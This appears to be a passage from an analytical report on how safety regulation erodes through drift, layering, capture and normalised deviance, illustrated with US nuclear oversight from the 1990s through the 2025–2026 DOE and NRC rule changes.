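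Drift can be deliberate. Hacker gives the example of a 1974 US law on employee benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and then only had to stop Congress from revising the clause. Galvin and Hacker (2020) add in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* that blocking an update is generally less visible than changing a rule, and harder to trace to anyone.

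According to Hacker, opponents of a policy choose their methods partly by how much discretion it gives the people who run it. Where officials have little discretion and repeal is difficult, opponents let the policy drift. Where officials have a lot, opponents can turn the policy to new purposes from inside, which political scientists call conversion. A licensing board with a duty to "protect the public" might, for example, start to count cheap electricity as protection. Opponents can also leave the old system in place and add an easier one beside it, which is known as layering. If a country keeps its strict licensing board but lets a ministry approve "experimental" plants, developers will soon label many of their plants experimental to avoid the board. The DOE's internal orders already give some American reactors a route to approval outside the NRC.

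Sometimes people break a rule so often that breaking it becomes normal practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any such damage. As the shuttles kept returning safely, the engineers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk.

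The same could happen at a plant that must shut down if a valve leaks more than one litre an hour. One night the valve leaks 1.2 litres an hour, the manager keeps the plant running, and nothing goes wrong. By the next winter 1.2 litres is normal and the staff are arguing about 1.5. Nobody has rewritten the rule or had to hide anything, and the staff may believe they are learning from experience. An inspector who judges the plant against its own recent records would see nothing unusual.

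### Capture

A regulator can be weak without being captured, though many people assume otherwise. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, gives the standard definition of capture as a process that directs policy away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's interests. The idea owes much to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and benefit from it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler "overclaims", according to a reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later.

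In the older theory, companies used regulation to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think companies now more often try to weaken regulation, which they call corrosive capture. This can happen without bribes. In "cultural capture", which the legal scholar James Kwak describes in the same book, regulators absorb the industry's worldview and believe they are serving the public when they advance its agenda. Suppose an inspector trained at the company she now inspects, uses its computer model because her agency has none, and meets its engineers every week but the plant's neighbours once a year. She may be honest and still ask only the questions the company would ask.

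Capture is hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that observers often infer it from suspicious circumstances. An often-cited example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the commission regulating railroads. Olney expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" more and more as it aged. He had a stake in the outcome, and his prediction does not prove anything about what the commission did.

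Carpenter and Moss want more evidence of regulatory capture than companies getting their way. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they require an accuser to specify what the public interest was and show that regulators abandoned it at the industry's urging. The reviewer calls this standard "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss admit that probably no case meets it without controversy.

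Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture from strong. In the simplest version, capture is weak while a regulation's benefit exceeds the sum of its cost and the damage from industry influence, and strong once the benefit falls below that sum. If the benefit is 100, the cost 40 and the damage 20, the regulation still does 40 units of good. If the damage grows by 10 every five years, the regulation does net harm within 25 years, although each increase is the same size. Moss and Carpenter believe that strong capture is rare, but even weak capture could be dangerous with a catastrophic technology. A licensing authority could approve many more dangerous projects than it once did and still leave the public better off than with no regulation at all.

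### Routes that need little or no public notice

US agencies must give public notice and invite comments before making most binding rules. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts their internal procedures, interpretations of existing rules and statements of policy, and lets them skip these steps for good cause. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency may reverse its own interpretation of a rule without inviting comments. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

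| Route | What happens | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Internal order | The agency instructs its own staff or contractors | The order, if the agency publishes it; older versions may be hard to find |
| Guidance | The agency explains how it reads a rule or will use its discretion | Usually a dated document, which readers must compare with earlier versions |
| Waiver | The agency frees one company from one requirement | A decision in that company's file; often nobody adds the waivers up |
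| Non-enforcement | The agency leaves violations unpunished | Sometimes a memo, often only a fall in the number of penalties |
| Direct final rule | The agency publishes a finished rule that takes effect unless it receives significant objections in time | The full text and the reasons, in the *Federal Register* |
| Delegation to industry | Company employees or trade bodies do checks that officials used to do | An agreement with the agency; the checks themselves may stay in company files |
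| Staff cuts | Inspectors leave and the agency does not replace them | Budgets and staff numbers, but no list of the inspections that never took place |
| Lapsed statute | Congress lets a law with an expiry date run out | The date in the law itself, with no vote to show who wanted it to end |

All of these have ordinary uses. Guidance spares small companies from hiring lawyers, and a rule written for one design may make no sense for another. But someone who wants to know the total effect has to collect the documents, work out what is missing and combine the rest. Publication doesn't guarantee attention either. The House committee that tried to save Red No. 3 in 1989 put its instruction to the FDA in a public report, where few people would look.

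Small losses of power at several stages also compound. Suppose a dangerous project is stopped only if staff refer it, reviewers recognise the danger and inspectors see that the company obeys the refusal. If the three stages work 97%, 97% and 96% of the time, the system stops about 90% of dangerous projects. If staff cuts, softer guidance and delegation each bring one stage down to 90%, the system stops only about 73%, though no manager would have reported a fall of more than seven percentage points. In the earlier example of 200 applications, a ban would then be justified at an expected loss of about $11 billion per dangerous project, down from about $50 billion.

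### Telling learning from erosion

Relaxing a rule may be the right thing to do. Regulators often start with strict limits because they know little, and a limit that never changes can waste money or block safer methods. When the NIH eased its 1976 rules on recombinant DNA, it had test results to support the change.

Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* sets out two objections to slippery-slope arguments that apply here. The first is that such arguments assume future officials can't refuse a bad step when they reach it. The second is that a decision that looks wrong today may look right later because people's values have changed. Volokh answers the first by pointing out that different officials, with different aims, may take the later step. He accepts that fear of the later step can do harm by defeating a first step that most people would have liked on its own. An agency that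 refuses every relaxation will therefore sometimes refuse a good one.

Four questions help to distinguish a regulator that is learning from one that is losing its power. The first is whether there is new evidence, meaning a result that could have gone the other way. A corrosion study of 200 tanks counts, but a few more years without an accident count for very little when accidents are rare. The second is whether someone outside the agency and the industry has reviewed the evidence and can publish a disagreement. The NIH, which relied mostly on biologists to judge its tests, did better on evidence than on outside review.

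The third test is whether the agency states the total effect of its changes. It should compare the new requirement with the original one and count every other relaxation since then. The fourth is whether the agency can reverse the change if it turns out to be a mistake. A two-year trial with the inspectors still employed is easy to reverse. Reversal is much harder once the inspectors have left and companies have built plants to the looser standard.

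The four tests apply to the reasons for a decision because its results may not appear for decades, so an unwise change could pass them all and a harmless one could fail. An agency could also apply the first three to rules it has not amended, because drift can change a rule's effect as much as an amendment can.

### Whether bans or reviews wear away faster

The mechanisms suggest that review usually wears away faster than a ban, with drift as the main exception.

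| Mechanism | More exposed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Small-change tolerance | Review | Each decision is an opportunity for a small change, while amending a ban is usually a visible act |
| Cost-lowering | Review | Each approval leaves trained staff and tested methods that make the next one cheaper |
| Attitude-altering | Review | An approval suggests that an activity is safe, and a ban suggests that it is wrong |
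| Political power | Review | Licences create companies and jobs, while an early ban keeps the industry from forming |
| Drift | Ban | The wording stays fixed while the technology changes, but reviewers can adapt |
| Capture | Review | Reviewers deal with applicants constantly and depend on their data |
| Normalisation of deviance | Either | People can recognise a breach of a ban more easily, but a ban on harmless things invites breaches |

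The earlier cases fit this pattern fairly well. No mining company had an Antarctic mine to defend when governments banned mining there, whereas fruit growers who already depended on Red No. 3 fought hard to keep it. The chemical weapons ban is less prone to drift because its definition works more like a standard.

Rizzo and Whitman explain that under a vague standard, officials who must treat similar cases alike can move from an easy case to a terrible one through a chain of cases that each resemble the last. A fixed limit stops this, but the slide can begin again when someone questions the limit. If a law sets it at 70, a critic can ask why 69 should be any different, and later ask the same about 68. Japan's parliament reopened the country's 40-year limit on reactors in 2023. Exceptions have a similar effect, because the more there are, the more easily an official who wants to grant another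 can find a precedent that fits.

A ban may therefore be harder to start weakening, but it can still fail quickly if people evade it. In the worked example, a rise in evasion from 5% to 10% removes the ban's whole advantage over a review that catches 90%. A government comparing the two has to estimate how well each will work in twenty years, when the people who designed the policy will probably have left office.

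### Safeguards

Rizzo and Whitman suggest placing an important line where an ordinary majority can't move it. The American voting age of 18 is arbitrary, but it can't shift a month at a time because it is in the Constitution. The Antarctic mining ban has similar protection and has held, though commercial pressure on it has been weak.

They also see value in presumptions, which allow an exception on strong proof. A presumption can outlast an absolute rule, because a hard case leads to an exception instead of an attack on the rule. The risk is that officials will treat the exceptions as precedents. Volokh also proposes a presumption against even small changes that could lead to very harmful ones, unless the small change has great benefits of its own. He argues that a firm limit on the last step can make the first step easier to agree on, because people who fear the last step no longer have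 to oppose everything that might lead to it.

Automatic updating is the obvious defence against drift. Galvin and Hacker give inflation indexing as an example, and a 2015 law requires US agencies to adjust most civil fines for inflation every year. This protects the value of fines but not the number of inspectors. A legislature could tie inspection budgets to the number of licensed plants, perhaps through fees.

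What happens when nobody acts also matters, as the two histories of Red No. 3 showed. If every waiver had an expiry date, a company that wanted to keep its waiver would have to apply again. Agencies can extend waivers, but each extension leaves a dated decision. An expiry date on the regulator's own powers weakens the regulator, because its opponents only have to block a renewal.

Moss and Carpenter collect proposals for preventing capture, including independent experts from varied backgrounds, official "devil's advocates" inside agencies, and more comments from state officials on federal rules. Another proposal would have the White House office that reviews new regulations also examine cases where an agency has failed to act. They take the apparent rarity of strong capture as a sign that existing defences, including courts, the press and notice and comment, work better than people think.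 This inference is weak because their standard of proof is so demanding that proven cases would be rare even if captured agencies were common. A study they describe of the US mine safety agency provides more direct evidence. It found that changes in political leadership and in public attention to mine safety affected enforcement, in addition to the industry's influence. Public attention therefore seems to help, but it may fade with time after an accident.

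Courts have also served as a safeguard in at least one case, *Public Citizen v. Young*, in which the FDA had published a decision that a private group could challenge. Staff cuts and non-enforcement often leave no decision to challenge, so protection against them depends mostly on someone outside the agency counting its inspections and penalties every year and publishing the totals.

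## How were US nuclear safety standards relaxed before 2025?

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, spent a year investigating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), long before Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 required the agency to rewrite its rules. Reporters read tens of thousands of pages of studies, inspection reports and policy statements covering four decades, toured old plants, and interviewed managers, regulators, engineers and neighbours (Donn 2011, *AP Aging Nukes (Part-1)*). They published in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. The United States then had 104 working reactors, and the NRC had already extended the original 40-year licences of 66 of them by 20 years.

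Donn found the same sequence many times. Equipment wore until it violated a limit or came close. The NRC and the industry then did research and concluded that the limit was "unnecessarily conservative", and the NRC relaxed it. The reactor complied again although nobody had repaired it. Several engineers and former regulators told the AP, without prompting, that this was called "sharpening the pencil".

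The reporters were looking for relaxations, so their examples don't show how often the NRC tightened its rules in the same years. Some of their numbers are also imprecise. Wear clearly contributed to 26 of the 226 early safety alerts that the NRC had issued since 2005, and probably contributed to another 113 that lacked detail, so it could have played a part in anywhere from 12% to 62% of the alerts.

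### What the limit on brittle vessels was for

The most serious example concerns the steel vessel that holds a reactor's fuel. Over decades, neutrons from the chain reaction make the steel brittle. Engineers track this damage with a "reference temperature". Well above that temperature, steel under strain stretches before it breaks, but well below it, the steel can crack suddenly. The reference temperature is low in a new vessel and rises with each year of operation.

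During normal operation this hardly matters, because the vessel is very hot. The danger comes in an emergency. If a pipe breaks or a valve sticks open, pumps inject cold water to keep the fuel from melting. The inner surface of the vessel cools first, and the hotter steel behind it keeps it from shrinking, which puts it under tension. Pressure inside the vessel adds to that tension. A small welding flaw may then grow into a crack, which can spread through the wall if the steel around it has cooled too far. A plant has spare pumps and pipes but only one vessel, and a split vessel can't keep the fuel under water.

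The limit on the reference temperature keeps a gap between the temperature at which the steel turns brittle and the temperature to which an emergency might cool it. According to Donn, the NRC first raised the limit by 50% and then, in 2010, to 78% above the original. A percentage of a Fahrenheit temperature has no physical meaning, so these figures show that the gap shrank but not by how much.

The old limit could contribute to a reactor's closure. In the Democracy Now! interview *New Exposé Reveals Nuclear Regulatory Commission Colluded with Industry*, Donn said that the Yankee Rowe reactor in Massachusetts closed in the early 1990s largely because of worries about its vessel. He also said that regulators could have asked owners about annealing, a heat treatment that makes the steel less brittle, before looking for reasons to relax the standard.

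Peter Lyons, a former NRC commissioner, told the AP that plenty of research supported the new limit. In a 1999 review, the NRC had linked some of that research to the financial pressure that deregulation put on plants and to owners' wish to run them beyond 40 years. It said that for these reasons it and the industry were considering refinements "with an eye to reducing known over-conservatisms". An NRC spokesman said that motives are irrelevant if the technology works. Motives don't change whether a single result is correct, but they affect which limits researchers choose to re-examine, and few owners would pay for a study of whether a limit was too lax. No American reactor vessel has broken, but none has been severely chilled in an emergency while at the new limit, so the evidence for the limit comes from tests and calculations.

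### Leaking valves and cracked tubes

In boiling water reactors, valves on the main steam pipes must close in an accident to keep radioactive steam inside. The general standard allowed each valve to leak 11.5 cubic feet an hour, or 46 for four valves. In 1999 the NRC let individual plants apply for a limit of up to 200 cubic feet an hour for all four valves combined, so the combined limit could rise a little more than fourfold. The AP described the new limit as up to 20 times the original, which would be roughly right only if one valve did nearly all the leaking.

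Even after the limit was raised, one reactor at the Hatch plant in Georgia reported a combined steam leak of 574 cubic feet an hour in 2007, almost three times the new maximum. Whether a leak that large would harm anyone depends on the rest of the plant working in an accident. But when regulators raise a limit to accommodate worn equipment, they lose a warning that the equipment is wearing out.

The tubes in a steam generator carry hot radioactive water past the clean water that becomes steam. If a tube bursts, radioactive gas can bypass the containment building and escape, and losing too much water can leave the fuel uncooled. The NRC's standard allowed no crack deeper than 40% through the tube wall. By the early 1990s many plants could not easily meet it. The Catawba plant near Charlotte found more than 8,000 corroded tubes, over half its total.

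In 1995 NRC staff issued alternative criteria that let a reactor keep running if its steam generator tubes passed a remote electrical check called the eddy-current test. Otherwise, the operator might have had to repair or remove many tubes. Joe Hopenfeld, an engineer at the agency, objected that several corroded tubes might burst at once. In 2001 the NRC's advisory committee reported that the staff had acknowledged the method might miss some cracks of "objectionable depth" and leave them in service until the next inspection. At the Indian Point plant near New York City, postponed inspections allowed a tube to burst in 2000, which released radioactive material.

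### How the NRC and the industry replied

The NRC (2011) replied on June 21, 2011 that it accepts changes to standards only when they maintain acceptable safety, and that these changes can add requirements. It cited a good example of strict enforcement at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, where its inspectors found faults in the flood plan in 2010 and made the owner correct them. The Missouri River flooded a year later, and the NRC judged the plant well placed to withstand the flood. The agency also said it makes decisions significant to safety without considering the cost to plant operators.

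The industry's policy organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2011), answered the same day with data on plant performance:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Events since 2001 that the NRC classed as significant for public health or safety | One, at Davis-Besse in 2002 |
| Plants reporting degraded steam generator tubes, 1980s | 15 |
| The same, 1990s | 7 |
| The same, 2000 to 2004 | 5 |
| The same, since 2005 | None |
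| Share of maximum possible output that plants produced, past decade | About 90% each year |
| Spending on new equipment and other capital projects, 2009 | About $6.5 billion |

The institute also disputed the AP's count of seven tube ruptures in 1993, because it could find none in the NRC's records. The tube figures are the best evidence that plants became safer while the rules became looser, though the decline was uneven, and the rate was higher in 2000 to 2004, at one plant a year, than in the 1990s. The institute credits the decline to better water chemistry, better alloys and the replacement of dozens of steam generators. The figures are therefore encouraging about the new equipment, but they are weak evidence of whether the 1995 test was adequate for the old equipment.

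High output is a poor measure of safety, because a plant can run without interruption either when it is well maintained or when it puts off inspections. Davis-Besse was putting off inspections before 2002, and the NRC rated it a good performer.

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio, which FirstEnergy owned at the time. The vessel head, a carbon steel lid about six inches thick, is bolted to the top of the reactor vessel. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through the head, most of them to guide the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps to control the reaction but can corrode carbon steel that stays wet. A thin stainless steel lining protects the inside of the head, but the outside is unlined because water isn't supposed to reach it.

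In early 2001, engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles instead of along them. If such a crack went all the way around, the pressure could force the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. On August 3, the NRC sent a bulletin to owners of similar reactors, asking those at highest risk to inspect by December 31 or justify waiting longer. In *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's Office of the Inspector General (2002) reported that staff said they chose the date to give owners five months to plan and had not based it on any scientific analysis.

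FirstEnergy wanted to delay the shutdown until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. It told the NRC that an earlier shutdown would be expensive and might affect the winter electricity supply. NRC staff were unconvinced. All six other reactors of the same make had cracked and leaking nozzles, and FirstEnergy's past inspections had been poor. They covered 65 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000, because deposits of boric acid hid the rest. Four nozzles had never been inspected.

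These details come from the order that the staff drafted to shut the plant down by December 31. Travers (2001), the agency's most senior staff official, sent it to the five commissioners on November 21 in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*. He told them that the staff meant to issue the order after at least five working days. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection. The document was marked as not for public disclosure, but the NRC later released it, with some parts removed, under the Freedom of Information Act.

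The NRC never issued the order. On about November 27 one of its senior managers phoned FirstEnergy's president, told him that the order was with the commissioners and asked what the company could offer instead. That afternoon FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, have an operator ready to start the emergency cooling, and shut down by February 16. The next day the NRC met the company in public, and then 12 to 16 NRC staff met in private. Three of them voted for the shutdown order. The manager in charge then held a second vote on a narrower question, whether a nozzle was likely to break off before February 16, and everyone agreed that it was not. Nobody could later give the Inspector General any record of the discussion or a list of who attended.

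The commissioners' assistants had asked the staff why the plant would be safe on December 31 but not a few days later, and the staff had no good answer. People can ask the same question about any fixed limit, and the NRC had made this one easier to challenge by letting owners argue for a later date.

The plant shut down on February 16. In early March, workers found a cavity about the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Boric acid from a cracked nozzle had eaten through all six inches of steel. Only the lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge, kept the water in. The NRC later determined that the head could have burst within two months.

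### Was the delay a mistake?

The Inspector General concluded that the delay was due "in large part" to a wish to save FirstEnergy money. He also found that the NRC seemed to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant. The director responsible for reactors told him that staff could properly consider an owner's costs as long as safety came first. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's 2011 statement that it ignored such costs.

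The commissioners rejected nearly all of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003), the chairman, replied for all five and called the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He accepted only part of one, about late paperwork and a misunderstanding over the company's promises. He made two strong points, that the staff had correctly predicted the type and size of the nozzle cracks, and that it was unfair to judge them by corrosion they had known nothing about.

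A later review weakens the second point. The congressional auditors now known as the Government Accountability Office examined the NRC's risk estimate in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The NRC put the chance of a nozzle failure causing a serious leak at one in 50 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the core at about one in 370. Together, these give an extra risk of core damage of about one in 18,500 a year, roughly doubling the plant's normal risk. NRC guidance generally ruled out permanent changes that added more than one in 100,000 a year. For the seven-week delay, the NRC estimated an extra risk of one in 200,000, ten times its guideline for temporary relaxations.

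The estimated risk was therefore too high by the NRC's own standards, even without counting the corrosion. GAO's consultants added that the staff should have considered corrosion, because French plants had dealt with it for years and an internal NRC memo had mentioned the possibility in 1994. They also thought a proper uncertainty analysis would have shown that the estimate had little value. NRC officials answered that the extra risk was brief and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants.

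The harm from the delay depends on how fast the cavity grew. FirstEnergy's first analysis and GAO's account both described corrosion that developed over years. If so, an inspection in December would have found nearly the same cavity. In 2007 the NRC learned of a consultant's report, commissioned by FirstEnergy for an insurance dispute, which concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but if it is correct, the seven extra weeks may have mattered a great deal.

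The larger failure was that nobody found the corrosion earlier, and here the NRC had lost several safeguards without changing a rule:

- In 1999 it closed the office that collected lessons from incidents at all plants, which it had set up on GAO's advice, and gave the work to other offices to save money.
- In 2000 it dropped its inspection procedure for boric acid corrosion, which inspectors had rarely used because other work took priority.
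- Because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer, it gave Davis-Besse fewer inspections. A resident inspector saw evidence of rust and acid on the head in 2000 but did not recognise what it meant.
- Its limit on unexplained leaks, set in 1973, was one gallon a minute. The leak that caused the cavity was probably about one-fortieth of that.

FirstEnergy had also deceived the NRC, which fined it $5.5 million. Courts convicted two plant employees of hiding the deterioration. The NRC ordered more thorough inspections of vessel heads at all plants and trained its inspectors to recognise the problem. But it rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, because it considered its existing guidance sufficient. In 28 years it had ordered only one operating plant to close, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep.

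### Fire rules that went unenforced

In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables with a candle he was using to look for air leaks. The fire disabled much of the plant's safety equipment. In 1980 the NRC adopted detailed rules that, among other things, required plants to keep the cables of backup systems apart or behind fire barriers, so that one fire could not destroy both sets. Many plants never fully complied.

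In 2004 the NRC gave plant owners an alternative to its fire protection rules while keeping the old rules in place, which is an example of layering. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in 2011 that companies could design their own fire protection based on a risk analysis by their own engineers. While companies wrote the new plans and the NRC reviewed them, inspectors would write up only the most serious violations, rated red on a four-colour scale. The industry had asked for this approach, and the NRC's guides relied heavily on text from the Nuclear Energy Institute. The NRC replied that the institute was not its only source.

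There is a reasonable case for the new route, because a rule from 1980 could require expensive barriers where a fire would do little harm and leave a dangerous spot elsewhere unprotected. But the NRC suspended much of its enforcement before anyone knew whether the new plans were better, and the suspension lasted for years. The NRC's chairman at the time, Gregory Jaczko, called the lack of enforcement "unacceptable".

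### The 2019 vote

The flood at Fukushima was higher than the plant's designers had planned for. In 2012 the NRC therefore told US plant owners to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods, and to keep portable pumps and generators for use if a disaster cut off power and cooling. In 2015 it proposed a regulation to make the emergency measures permanent. The staff's final draft also required owners to protect this equipment against the recalculated hazards.

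On January 24, 2019, the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. Plants still had to keep the equipment, but the regulation required them to protect it only against the hazards assumed in their existing licences. If the new calculations showed a higher flood, the NRC would decide plant by plant whether to demand more. The majority considered these reviews sufficient and a general requirement unnecessary for adequate protection. Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented.

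The vote replaced a fixed requirement with case-by-case review, without new evidence that floods or earthquakes were less dangerous than the staff had thought. At some plants, the recalculated hazards were worse than the old ones. Many owners had already prepared for the new figures, so the practical loss may be small, but it is still a loss because owners can abandon voluntary precautions more easily than compulsory ones. Fort Calhoun's experience in 2011 supports the dissenters, because the NRC had enforced a flood requirement there before the river rose.

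### Who was told

Critics often describe changes like these as secret. The records show that this is true of only some of them:

| Step | What the NRC put on record | What outsiders could see at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tube test, 1995 | Alternative criteria from its staff | The criteria, though few people outside the industry could judge them |
| Valve leakage, 1999 | Separate licence amendments | A notice for each plant, but no total |
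| Office closed and corrosion procedure dropped, 1999 and 2000 | Internal reorganisation and a revised inspection programme | Very little; GAO explained the significance in 2004 |
| Davis-Besse delay, 2001 | Draft order in November; acceptance letter on December 4; reasons in December 2002 | One public meeting and the letter, but not the order or the reasons |
| Fire enforcement, 2004 | A new rule and an enforcement policy | Both documents, but not the violations that inspectors let pass |
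| Emergency plans, 2008 | A commissioners' vote letting junior staff approve changes that weaken plans | The vote, though later changes no longer needed one |
| Vessel limit, 2010 | A regulation, after a published proposal and public comments | The full text and the reasons |
| Flood protection, 2019 | A public vote and a regulation | The full text, the reasons and the dissents |

The NRC generally gave notice when it changed a regulation, but gave much less when it changed how it inspected plants or enforced the rules. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued, with some reason, that the agency's openness had made the AP's reporting possible, although the reporters also needed Freedom of Information requests and internal industry documents. Even the published changes attracted little attention until the AP put them together. Within days, the article led three senators to ask for a congressional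 investigation.

Licence renewal can also involve less independent checking than it seems to. Donn (2011), in *NRC and Industry Rewrite Nuke History*, reported that the NRC's review documents sometimes repeated the operator's application word for word, and that the agency did very little checking on site.

Some protection weakened without the NRC deciding to weaken it. In 1978 regulators set the evacuation planning zone at ten miles around each plant, and it was still ten miles in 2011. By then the average population inside these zones had grown by 62% since 1980, and the NRC had let owners increase their reactors' maximum power 139 times since 1977, so a severe accident could release more radioactive material near more people. Jaczko acknowledged in 2007 that some estimates of evacuation times were decades old. Later in 2011 the NRC adopted a rule, already in preparation when the AP published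 its investigation, that requires owners to update those estimates after every census but sets no maximum evacuation time.

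## How has US nuclear oversight changed since 2025?

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed the two executive orders that most changed how the government oversees reactors. Executive Order 14301 directed the Department of Energy (DOE) to approve at least three test reactors in a pilot programme and aim to start all three by July 4, 2026. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The DOE carried out its order largely out of public view, while the NRC published most of its proposals and took comments on them.

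### Orders that only the companies saw

The DOE regulates its own reactors through federal regulations, which it can change only after public notice and comment, and internal orders, which it can change without either. It used to post the orders in a public database, and they applied to a handful of reactors on government land. The pilot programme extended them to reactors that private companies build and pay for, including some outside the national laboratories. In June 2025 Seth Cohen, a DOE lawyer, told company heads that the department's job was "to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier". In August the DOE chose 11 projects from 10 companies, offering them no money but letting them test their designs without an NRC licence.

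Officials rewrote the orders over the autumn and winter and gave them to the companies. The public found out on January 28, 2026, when NPR published *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026). NPR had obtained more than a dozen of the new orders, which were over 750 pages shorter than the old ones, a cut of about two-thirds.

| Subject | Earlier orders | Rewritten orders |
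|---|---|---|
| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |
| Radioactive discharges into sewers outside federal ownership | "Prohibited", with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Water supplies | "Best available technology" to protect them from radioactive discharges | No such requirement |
| Radioactive waste | A 59-page manual | A 25-page order without the detailed rules on packaging and monitoring |
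| Critical safety systems | A named engineer responsible for each | No such requirement |
| Radiation doses | As low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) | No such requirement |

The change of wording on sewers is clearer evidence than the page count, because some of the old pages may have been repetitive. Any discharge outside the listed exceptions violated the old order, but under the new one the company can reply that it tried to avoid the discharge. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist who reviewed the orders for NPR, said that any change from "prohibited" or "must" to "should be" loosens a rule.

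The cuts may not even help the companies. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, told Brumfiel that detailed requirements had shown contractors how to comply. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, said the old orders also set out the steps for obeying other laws. A company that follows only the new order on sewers might break the Clean Water Act, which still applies.

The security order no longer has detailed rules on firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, said the order lets companies "write their own ticket". He was especially concerned because several of the new designs use more highly enriched uranium, which thieves might want.

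The DOE replied that it had shared early copies with the companies in an "iterative effort" to speed up its reviews while maintaining safety standards. But the copies NPR saw had "Approved" on their covers and were not marked as drafts. Some orders had dropped ALARA as early as August 2025, months before Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved the change. The department put the orders online in February 2026 and told NPR so in response to its Freedom of Information request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

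The DOE had not been required to consult the public about the orders. In January it also proposed dropping some worker safety standards, such as those on welding and breathing equipment, to speed up the programme. It had to publish that proposal because those standards are in federal regulations.

About 30 DOE experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing the 11 designs when NPR reported on the orders. Each company also had a "Concierge Team" that worked to speed up its application and reported directly to the energy secretary. This gave senior officials a way to press the reviewers for quick answers.

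The following Monday, the DOE announced that advanced reactors could be excluded from the main requirements of the National Environmental Policy Act. The law normally makes agencies study a project's effects and let the public comment. For reactors, it typically also required a written, public assessment of what an accident might do. The department argued that the new designs' safety features, fuel types and radioactive contents limit the harm. Companies must still ask for the exclusion, as NPR's *The Trump administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026) explains.

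Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, thought the exclusion was appropriate for some of the reactors and doubted that written comments had ever given the public much influence. Lyman replied that the designs had existed mainly on paper, so they needed more scrutiny before construction. For a design that nobody has run, Lyman's argument is stronger than Stein's. Stein noted that reviewers had not found that earlier DOE reactors did significant environmental damage, but this supports his case only to the extent that the new reactors resemble the earlier ones.

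### Five quick starts

The programme beat its deadline. By July 4, 2026, four reactors had "gone critical", meaning that their chain reactions had become self-sustaining. Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says* names them as Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, Valar Atomics' Ward 250, Deployable Energy's Unity and a reactor built by Aalo Atomics. Oklo's Groves-1 in Texas followed on August 5. Five reactors had gone critical under the DOE's pilot programmes by late November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), which also lists two experiments at a government site in Nevada.

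The Department of Energy (2026) described Aalo's start as a "zero-power" demonstration. At zero power, a chain reaction produces hardly any heat and few radioactive by-products. Engineers learn from such a test whether the fuel and controls behave as calculated, but very little about whether the reactor would stay cool or contain its radioactivity after months of hard use.

Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, which supports the programme, warns against treating the starts as proof that commercial reactors are close. It argues that past nuclear projects often went straight from paper to a full-scale plant and ran into unsolved problems when they were most expensive to fix. Small test reactors let companies find those problems early, which is a good reason to build them and also a reason to want strict orders for the first test of a new design.

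The new orders will face a harder test when a reactor runs at full power. In late October the DOE approved the final safety analysis for Radiant's one-megawatt Kaleidos, the first in the programme to cover full-power operation. On November 19 the company said it was in the last review before loading fuel. It plans to work up to the equivalent of 60 days at full power.

### The NRC's public rewriting

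Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC nine months to propose revised rules and eighteen to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. Several of the main proposals came out more than four months after the nine-month deadline.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Stage | Effect of public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | A new, optional way to license advanced reactors | Final | The NRC removed the term ALARA |
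| June | Security at nuclear plants | Proposed | |
| July 1 | Radiation protection, including ALARA | Proposed | |
| July 1 | Reactor licensing generally, 553 pages | Proposed | |
| October | Designs that the DOE or the military has already authorised | Final | The NRC clarified the wording |
| November 3 | Contested hearings | Final | The NRC dropped two proposals |
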